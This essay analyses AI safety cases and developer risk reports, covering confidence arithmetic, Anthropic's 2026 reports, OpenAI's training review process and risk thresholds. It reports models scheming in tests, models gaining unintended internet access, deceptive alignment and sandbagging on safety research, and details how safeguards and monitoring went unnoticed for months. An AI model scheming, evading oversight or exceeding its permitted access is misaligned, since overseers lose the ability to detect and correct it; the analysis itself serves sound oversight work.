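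A confidence of 77% describes how well the argument supports its conclusion. It does not mean a 23% chance of catastrophe, because a model may be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and is right 19 times out of 20. That record measures the forecaster's reliability, which is separate from the weather predicted for any one day.

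The calculation assumes that the claims are independent, which Barrett and colleagues doubt. The same staff and budget may support detection, revision and shutdown, so one weak team could undermine all three. But when all the claims must be true, a shared weakness makes the conclusion more likely than multiplication suggests. If five claims each have a 95% probability, the probability that all are true could be anywhere from 75%, if no two are ever false together, to 95%, if they are always false together. Multiplication gives about 77%.

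Assuming that flaws are independent overstates confidence when a developer offers two arguments and needs only one to be right. Barrett and colleagues suggest such backup arguments as a possible way to reach very high confidence. If each argument is 95% likely to be sound and their flaws are independent, there is a 99.75% chance that at least one is sound. The common-cause formula for two safeguards lowers this to 99.3% if a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, which would just meet the target for one component, and to 97.4% if half do. Two arguments that rely on the same hacking puzzles are therefore much less valuable than two that use different evidence.

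Multiplying the probabilities of individual claims also penalises thoroughness. Ten claims at 95% each give only 60% overall, so a developer can appear more confident by leaving assumptions unstated. Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues used, lets analysts correct for this by raising the figure by hand, but the correction depends on their judgement. Barrett and colleagues also propose panels of language models as a reproducible source for the underlying probabilities. Language models have judged their own uncertainty poorly in other tests, and here the outcome depends on the difference between 95% and 99.3%.

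The numbers are more useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would start with those that are likely to be correct, would most weaken the conclusion and take little effort to check. This ranking does not work for the doubt about whether a developer's monitoring would catch an unknown kind of attack. The developer should estimate the remaining risk, but it cannot estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has thought of.

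### Safety before the final test

In March 2026, Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York argued that AI safety cases take their name from engineering but omit much of the practice. They complain that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model, whereas engineers maintain them throughout a system's life. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the dangers throughout its development, and that passing tests without crashing is only part of the evidence. Unless AI developers adopt such methods, the success of safety cases in other industries gives them no reason to expect the same result.

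The criticism that safety-case proposals concentrate on the decision to release a model applies more to some of the 2024 proposals than to others. It fits Clymer et al. and Goemans et al., but Buhl et al. advise developers to sketch the argument during design, use it to choose safeguards such as filtering the training data, and update it after release, though they discuss this only briefly.

AI researchers also have reason to rely on tests done after training, because developers discover much of what a model can do only then. An aircraft engineer, by contrast, can calculate how a wing will bend before anyone builds it. Records of careful training decisions can show that the developer tried to limit a dangerous ability, but someone still has to test the model to find out whether this worked.

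Feakins and colleagues present their own example in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram that links goals to evidence. The top goal is that the AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. The example considers two ways it could lead to one. The model might enable someone to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it might appear to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others (deceptive alignment). For each danger, the developer must provide evidence of controls during development, at release and afterwards.

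One example of this reasoning concerns weapons. The training data contain dangerous knowledge that the developer cannot fully remove because there is too much text. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The person responsible for the risk then accepts what remains or pays for more safeguards.

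After an accident, investigators could see from such a record which safeguards the developer considered and who accepted the remaining risk. But the example gives no estimate of how far each safeguard reduces the risk. The two training methods also change the same model, so one weakness could defeat both. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If the test result carried over to ordinary use, even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 cases in a million tasks.

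A year earlier, Ibrahim Habli, one of the York researchers, had led a broader proposal, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The developer weighs safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness, connects the technical evidence to the social setting, and follows established safety practice. Because the argument starts from the setting of use, a hospital could first decide what a safe note-taking tool must do on its wards and then ask for evidence that the model does it. The approach suits a product with a known use better than a public chatbot, whose developer has to consider many settings at once.

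*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes software to help keep a safety case up to date, using the cyber template as its example. The software links claims to measurements and prompts the developer to review a claim when a measurement it depends on changes. Buhl and colleagues give a simple example in which a safety case relies on a model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, so the developer should track the actual share after release. Automatic links would save much of the work of revising a long document every time a model changes. However, they cannot warn of a danger that nobody chose to measure, and someone still has to act on the warnings.

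### Who argues the other side

Leveson's worry that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias applies to AI companies too. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that researchers think less clearly about danger when their job is to show that a model is safe. He also thinks a company would very likely carry on even if its researchers could not make a good case. He would rather companies publish risk reports, which collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, and let independent experts review them.

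Greenblatt considers the reply that developers should bear the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, a failed safety case shows that the company cannot demonstrate safety, which sounds like a reason to stop, whereas a risk report on the same model might find no compelling evidence of danger and make it sound acceptable to continue. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but doubts that a bad safety case would provoke strong action. He would still let a developer include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

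Feakins and colleagues answer that engineers should use a safety case to gather evidence about risk throughout development, and they see Greenblatt's complaint as supporting their own. Starting earlier would give engineers more chances to fix what they find, but it would not remove the bias, because they would still be trying to reach the same conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues accept that the writers of a safety case will be biased and want opponents to challenge them. Team members would look for flaws first, then other experts in the company, and then outsiders. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a court, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution largely cancel out. As evidence, they cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile-defence system.

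Clymer and colleagues similarly want outside experts to write a "risk case" for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases after the Nimrod inquiry. But the ministry rejected a proposal to replace safety cases with risk cases, so its decision is weak evidence against using both.

The comparison with a court leaves out the judge, whom neither side employs. If a company's own managers make the decision, they have a commercial reason to side with the defence. Without access to the model and internal records, outside opponents can criticise only what the company has chosen to write down.

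Touzet and colleagues object that even a flawless safety case would not map all the ways a model could cause harm. The writer of a safety case looks for the least evidence that credibly supports a claim, whereas a risk modeller traces the events that lead from a hazard to harm. A safety case leaves out even more when it relies on substitute tests. For example, a developer may replace the claim that a model cannot help someone attack a power grid with the claim that the model scores badly on hacking puzzles, but the puzzles contain no grid operators, alarms or backup supplies. Touzet and colleagues therefore want developers to build risk models as well and use the results as evidence in their safety cases.

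Feakins and colleagues also put hazard identification and risk assessment before the argument, so the two groups largely agree on the order of work. The objection is a good reason not to base a release on a safety case alone, but risk models miss scenarios too. In its cyber study, SaferAI, where most of Touzet's co-authors work, assigned zero probability to routes to harm that it had not listed. The cyber template at least includes a claim about unknown attacks, which reviewers can challenge.

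## Risk reports and training reviews published by developers

Anthropic has published risk reports of roughly the kind Greenblatt recommends since October 2025. OpenAI chose safety cases instead, and in September 2026 it published guidelines for the ones its staff should write before training a model further. At both companies, employees assess the risks their own employer creates. A nuclear operator also writes its own safety analysis, but that analysis covers the whole plant and a regulator's staff review it, including numbers they can check. The regulator can also refuse to let the plant run.

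### Anthropic's reports from 2025 to 2026

In the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. Anthropic explained in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) that it had removed some text that could help people misuse models or reveal commercial secrets. Both groups of reviewers could read the removed text and comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

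Anthropic published two more reports in February 2026. The *Sabotage Risk Report* dealt with a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the *Risk Report* (2026) also covered dangers other than sabotage. Anthropic's safety policy now calls for a general report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi lists what each report should contain, including threat models, evidence, safeguards and a review of past decisions.

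The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. It considers three ways a catastrophe could begin. A misaligned model, meaning one that acts in ways its developer would find clearly objectionable, might damage an organisation that relies on it. AI might automate research so quickly that people lose control of it or a few gain too much power. A model might also help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The report also covers Model 2, which is slightly more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and used only by Anthropic's staff. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-release tests.

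Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. It cited recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments would probably still support "very low". The change therefore reflects less trust in those arguments rather than a new estimate of the danger. According to Webull, Anthropic was also less confident in its rating for automated research than in earlier reports.

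### Splitting expected harm into terms

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains how the August report reaches its misalignment rating. Anthropic divides the total catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned models, with safeguards in place, into three parts. The first is harm from misalignment that arises by accident in training and acts through one of eight listed pathways, such as holding back effort on safety research, corrupting the training data of later models or undermining decisions in major governments. The second is harm from accidental misalignment through any other pathway, and the third is harm from misalignment that somebody created on purpose.

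Anthropic then divides the first part by type of misalignment. For each type,

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The table follows the interpretation of the ratings in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across many kinds of input, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only with some kinds.

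| Type of misalignment | Chance | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | See previous column | Low |

In a longer review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that these divisions are true by definition. They help readers see where each judgement enters, but they do not make the judgements any easier.

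Verbal risk ratings are also harder to add than numbers. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as low, and a sum of harms cannot be smaller than its largest part, so, as thezvi notes, the total must be at least low. "Very low" could still describe the eight listed pathways, but it could describe the total only if "low" meant something different in the two ratings.

### Claims that rest on seeing nothing

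Anthropic supports its ratings with eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine its oversight without being noticed, and the evidence for it comes largely from tests in which models did badly at this. Several later claims then treat the lack of any sighting as evidence of safety:

- Claim 2, that known misalignment would do little catastrophic harm, rests partly on Anthropic having seen no hidden kind alongside the mild kinds it knows about.
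- Claim 3, that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, relies on its absence from earlier models trained in similar ways.
- Claim 4 makes a similar argument for context-dependent misalignment, with less confidence because there are fewer chances to see it.
- Claim 5 assumes that a model causing harm would try repeatedly, so that staff would detect at least one attempt and respond.

Claim 7, that the eight pathways are enough, has a related weakness, because it depends on Anthropic's staff having thought of no other important pathways. Claim 8, by contrast, is that deliberately creating misalignment would be difficult and that few people would have a motive to do it.

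Finding no fault can be good evidence that none exists if the search was thorough. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of a serious fault at 10%. If staff would notice such a fault 90% of the time and have noticed nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would notice it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 7%, so the search has added little.

Anthropic's record in 2026 suggests it should not assume the higher figure. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says the earliest of the incidents in Claude's cybersecurity tests happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By thezvi's count, the model had unintended internet access 141,006 times in these tests before anyone noticed. The incidents are direct evidence of how well Anthropic notices problems,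 though it may watch its staff's everyday use of models more closely than it watched those test transcripts.

The claims can also fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the others fail too. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe fault has a 1% chance of occurring and that safeguards would miss a tenth of the harm. The expected harm is then 1/1,000 of what the fault would cause without safeguards. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that Claim 1 is wrong, in which case the figures would be 30% and 90%. Including that possibility makes the expected harm more than six times as high, and most of it comes from the unlikely case. This also supports thezvi's objection to the assertion in Claim 6 that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, because a company that has not noticed a fault is badly placed to limit its effects.

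### Eleven months without the biological filters

The August report also disclosed that a safeguard had not been working. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

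A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking, along with the logging of suspicious conversations. This was a common-cause failure, because one setting disabled both the safeguard and the record that would have shown it was off. Contractor vetting, another safeguard, was also weak. Anthropic says many of the outside vendors that did the vetting could not have screened out even the less capable of the malicious actors it worries about.

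After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them and another 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

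That is somewhat reassuring. All 30 of the red-teaming transcripts that were read were clean, but at 95% confidence, as many as about 35 of the full 378 could still be bad. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, so all 378 were worth reading. The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Staff could estimate this by adding transcripts they know to be dangerous to the set and counting how many the model flags.

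The February report did not cover the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered. That admission matters more than the new rating because it applies to every safeguard whose operation nobody has checked.

Nuclear operators have had the same kind of failure. When the accident at Three Mile Island began, closed valves were blocking the emergency supply of water to the steam generators, and the operators took eight minutes to discover this. A probabilistic risk assessment allows for hidden faults in standby equipment with a simple approximation:

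chance that the equipment is unavailable = rate of hidden faults × half the time between tests

The half appears because a fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests. A monthly test would therefore have found the missing classifiers after about two weeks on average, and after a month at most. Testing a filter is much cheaper than testing a pump. A developer could test every route to the model daily by sending a request that the filter should block and checking that it does.

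American plants also have deadlines for repairs. An operator who finds a backup diesel generator out of order often has 72 hours to fix it before having to start shutting down the reactor. The deadline depends on the state of the equipment, so the operator does not have to show that anyone was in danger.

The comparison is inexact because the classifiers kept working on ordinary customers' traffic, so the gap was more like a pipe bypassing a relief valve than a failed valve. Plant operators also usually learn quickly when a missing safeguard has led to an accident, whereas someone could get advice on a biological weapon and do nothing visible with it for years.

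Anthropic learned about a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the access path the same day. The response time was good, but it does not show how quickly the company would have found the problem without the tip.

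Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this. The Next Web found no rival that had published a comparable disclosure about its own safeguards. Ranking companies by the number of failures they admit would therefore put the most open one last.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Anthropic's reports assess models that already exist. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that assessment start earlier. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The Hugging Face intrusion, which began in OpenAI's own tests, had made the need for earlier assessment obvious.

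*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review procedure in OpenAI's safety guidelines for training AI. The training team writes a safety case covering how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run.

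Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. If someone discovers a weakness that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, staff must start a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, the company would investigate the cause, notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

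The automatic pause is the strongest of these measures because a training run no longer continues by default when an employee is busy or reluctant to act. The written dissent partly answers Leveson's objection to safety cases by giving one person the job of looking for danger. However, that person still works for the company and may have much less time than the team that wrote the case.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access and stops the work automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI also has a mechanism to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, a figure that an outside inspector could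 check by timing it.

OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. This fairly explains why it is difficult to predict what a model will do, but it is a weaker excuse for gaps in containment and monitoring, which consist largely of ordinary software that engineers can test in the usual ways.

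### Who reviews the reviewers

Outside review of these documents has been useful but patchy. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February report's argument that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic shared unpublished material for the review. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high, but a nuclear regulator that reached the same view of a safety analysis could withhold a licence until the operator improved the analysis.

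Anthropic's policy commits it only to "work towards" comprehensive public review by outsiders. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report.

Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the August draft and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model called the misalignment section largely faithful but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had cut a whole incident when the company could have described it in general terms. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report without fully addressing them. The review was more specific in its criticism than many human reviews, but it can't replace an independent one because Anthropic trained the model.

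A review of a report can also miss whatever the report leaves out. Checking the reasoning in the February report would not have revealed the missing classifiers, because the report did not mention the affected platforms. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes audits that are closer to a plant inspection. Outside auditors would have secure access to private information, which they would use to verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices against standards. The paper's four "AI Assurance Levels" range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. An auditor could ask for a list of every route to a model and test the classifiers on each.

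Outside review also depends on what staff may tell the reviewers. On 9 October 2026, eleven days after publishing its training guidelines, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

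The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true if staff and managers interpreted the information-sharing rules differently. Either way, colleagues who have to write a formal dissent may now worry about the consequences for themselves. OpenAI could reduce that worry by publishing rules on what staff may give to an evaluator and letting someone outside the management chain hear disputes about those rules.

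### Numbers, scope and the power to stop

A licence holder's numbers need not be probabilities. American rules require reactor operators to show by calculation that, if the reactor lost its coolant, the metal casing of the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Reviewers can repeat the calculation and check the result against the limit. They cannot check a rating of "low" this way, and nobody can say whether the move from "very low" to "low" meant that the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Anthropic is right not to invent a precise figure, but it could attach a wide numerical range to each word, as Wisakanto and colleagues do with their bands, and publish measured figures for its safeguards, such as the share of traffic that each filter covers.

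The August report covers more than most pre-release tests because it includes models that only staff use. It assesses both the absolute risk and how much Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models. thezvi finds it odd that cyberattacks are not one of the three main threats, and objects that the misalignment section excludes careless work and honest mistakes. Events in July 2026 support both complaints. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face was a cyber incident, and thezvi argues that most of what went wrong inside OpenAI was incidental damage rather than intentional harm.

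Anthropic also changed two of its capability thresholds. The threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" malicious actors, but The Next Web reports that it now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift to malicious actors but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a nuclear operator whose plant was close to a limit could not rewrite that limit itself.

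Neither company's documents give an outsider the power to block a release. Anthropic's reports follow a separate timetable and do not have to be finished before a model is released. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-author of the 2025 pilot, regards this as an advantage. Writers have less reason to play down bad news when their report cannot delay a launch, but a bad finding may arrive after the model is in use.

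OpenAI's vetoes come before the decision, but the leaders who hold them read the same safety case and work for the same company, so their judgements are not independent. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) proposes a stricter test of such arrangements, which requires a named person, a date, a number and a means of stopping that someone has used or tested. OpenAI has published a number, 35 seconds, and its guidelines name the offices that hold a veto.

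*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that it says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's safety framework requires it to halt development when a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, until it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* calls this circular, because OpenAI has never published the standard. The company's own Safety and Security Committee may know exactly what the standard requires, but outsiders cannot tell whether a pause ended because the safeguards were ready or because the delay had become too damaging to the business.

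## Who sets the acceptable level of risk

OpenAI and most other developers decide for themselves how much risk from a model is acceptable. OpenAI, for example, wrote the standard for ending its own pause. For industrial and nuclear plants, a public authority sets the acceptable level and defines it partly by the amount of harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats a site's risk as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of sudden accidental death.

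### Limits on ability and limits on harm

Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers' safety policies, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative limit on risk. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares 12 developers' policies, defines these as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. The table gives examples from the policy versions that Bengio and colleagues compared.

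| Developer | What triggers action | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm | Halt development until safeguards meet its "Critical" standard |
| Meta | A "critical" level of risk | Stop development |
| Magic | Scores on ability benchmarks | Run further tests and add safeguards, or halt development |
| NVIDIA | The top score on its five-point risk scale | Seek approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's own ethics committee |

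Magic and xAI set numerical thresholds, but the numbers are test scores. Some developers do define the harm they want to avoid. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI counts harm as severe if it means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition specifies how bad an event would be but not an acceptable probability. A company could use the same definition whether it accepted a 1 in 100 chance of such an event each year or only 1 in a million.

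Capability thresholds have the practical advantage that a tester can check them before release. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends combining them with risk thresholds, which it describes as more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. A developer would first state how much risk is too much, use that limit to choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for its decisions.

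Suppose that 200 criminal groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a billion-dollar cyberattack. The yearly chance of at least one such attack is about 2%. If the developer decides that its model may add at most one percentage point to that figure, each group's chance can rise to about 1.5 in 10,000. Experts might judge that a model able to solve one-hour hacking puzzles would raise each group's chance to 1.2 in 10,000, and that one able to solve five-hour puzzles would raise it to 2 in 10,000. The capability threshold then belongs somewhere between one-hour and five-hour puzzles.

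The experts' estimates may well be wrong, as SaferAI's work on converting benchmark scores into probabilities suggests. But anyone who sees the calculation can dispute those estimates and move the capability threshold without revisiting how much risk to accept. A developer that doesn't first set an acceptable level of risk still accepts some level, but nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows what it is.

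Koessler and her co-authors thought regulators should ultimately set harm-based limits. In practice, companies took on the job when 16 of them promised, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Deepika Raman, Nada Madkour and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, offered them guidance in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper advises aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because waiting for better data could mean setting limits only after the harm has occurred.

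Their proposals cover eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, socioeconomic disruption, weapons and cyberattacks. Most developers' lists are shorter, though NVIDIA's includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. Bengio and colleagues point out that the policies give less attention to unlawful surveillance and to intimate images made without consent. A limit that covers only single catastrophes would not stop a product that slightly harmed each of a million people.

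*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 developers on 65 criteria, many adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance on the grounds that people may expect similar assurance from AI companies. The criteria are a fair test of whether a developer has a risk limit, an owner for each risk and a procedure for escalation, but they cannot determine what the limit should be.

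### Copying a plant's number

British regulators treat a yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 as the most that a site may impose on any member of the public. If 5,000 people near a plant all faced that risk, one would die every two years on average. If the 1.2 billion people who use OpenAI's products each week faced it, 120,000 would die every year. Even a risk of 1 in a million, which the regulators regard as broadly acceptable, would mean 1,200 deaths a year.

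The limit works for plants because it protects the most exposed neighbour, and most people live too far away to be at risk. A chatbot has no nearest neighbour, so the closest equivalent may be a vulnerable group, such as teenagers who talk to it for hours a day. A regulator would have to identify that group before applying the limit. People who have never used the model can also be harmed, for example if a criminal uses it to shut down their hospital.

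Limits on large accidents have a different problem, which is deciding what counts as one site. If regulators allowed each of 100 models a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident killing 50 people, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 2% a year. Plant risks add up in the same way, but regulators know how many plants there are, and a plant's neighbours are exposed to only a few of them, whereas everyone may be exposed to every model. A limit per model would also give developers a reason to split one product into several, and it would be unclear whether an update came under the old allowance or got a new one. A limit for each company, or for the whole industry, would avoid this, but somebody would have to divide it up.

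The regulator would also have to choose which estimate to compare with the limit. In the earlier worked example of misuse, the central estimate was 1 in 10,000 a year, half the limit of 1 in 5,000. The average of the simulated answers was about 7 in 10,000, more than three times the limit. The NRC compares averages with its safety goals, so a reactor with the same uncertainty would fail a test that a developer could pass by reporting the central estimate.

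Benefits complicate the comparison further. If a model's medical advice saved 10,000 lives a year, 1,200 deaths might be acceptable overall, and a regulator that considered only the deaths would ban something that saves lives. But a limit on individual risk exists partly to stop the harm from falling on the same people, even when the total benefit is larger. Governments usually decide whether they want nuclear power before a regulator judges a particular reactor. Nobody makes a comparable decision about a general-purpose model, because its benefits depend on uses that customers have yet to invent.

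### When the possible loss has no ceiling

British plant operators must also reduce risks below the upper limit until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. The Court of Appeal set out the test in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by the collapse of an underground roadway. Applied to a catastrophe, it requires an operator to spend up to

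most it must spend = deaths prevented × value of preventing a death × disproportion factor

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and a safeguard that halved the chance would prevent 500. If preventing a death is worth £2 million and "grossly" means ten times, the developer must spend up to £10 billion a year on the safeguard. If the chance is really 1 in a million, the limit falls to £100 million. A hundredfold disagreement about the probability is ordinary for such events, and it would decide whether the developer had to install a safeguard with an annual cost between those two figures.

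Costs and benefits are harder still to weigh when the possible loss is human extinction. If the loss has no upper limit, every safeguard is worth its cost however small the chance, so there is no point at which the developer may stop spending. If the regulator caps the loss, the choice of cap determines which safeguards are required. An operator would ordinarily avoid much of this arithmetic by following recognised good practice, but developers have had little time to establish any. For such outcomes, a fixed requirement seems more workable than a balance of costs. For example, the model might not be allowed to run without a tested means of stopping it, though someone would still have to decide how reliable that means must be.

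### Adding a little to what exists

Measuring only marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do, avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to estimate the total risk of a biological attack. It is also fair to the developer, since withholding a model does little good if people can download an equally helpful one for free.

The objection is that small increases add up. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises the risk of an attack by no more than 10% over the tools then available, and 20 successive releases each raise it by 5%. Every release passes, and the risk ends up at

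1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

times its original level. With a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before the first release, the second release would already break the 10% limit.

A fixed baseline disadvantages the second developer, whose model adds no more risk than the first did, and blocking that model would leave the first one in use. Marginal risk is a sound guide for someone deciding whether to release one model, but a government can't use it to judge whether the total risk has become too high. Pollution regulators face the same problem when many factories discharge into one river, but they can limit the total discharge, whereas no single AI company can impose a limit on its competitors.

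Developers' policies can make the drift easier. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It first had to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

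### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to, for example, public health and safety. The safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must comply with the Act by other means.

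A signatory must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may also add risk estimates to these tiers. It must allow a safety margin and explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict or withdraw it.

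The company therefore still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it has to justify that level to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which receives a report on each model, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and order it to restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

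These powers are fairly close to a nuclear regulator's, except that developers don't need a licence before release and the Commission has no numerical risk limit to enforce. If the Commission rejected a developer's tiers as too lax, they would be disputing what "acceptable" means, and a court might eventually have to decide.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. An incident of one of these kinds that killed 500 people would exceed the law's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

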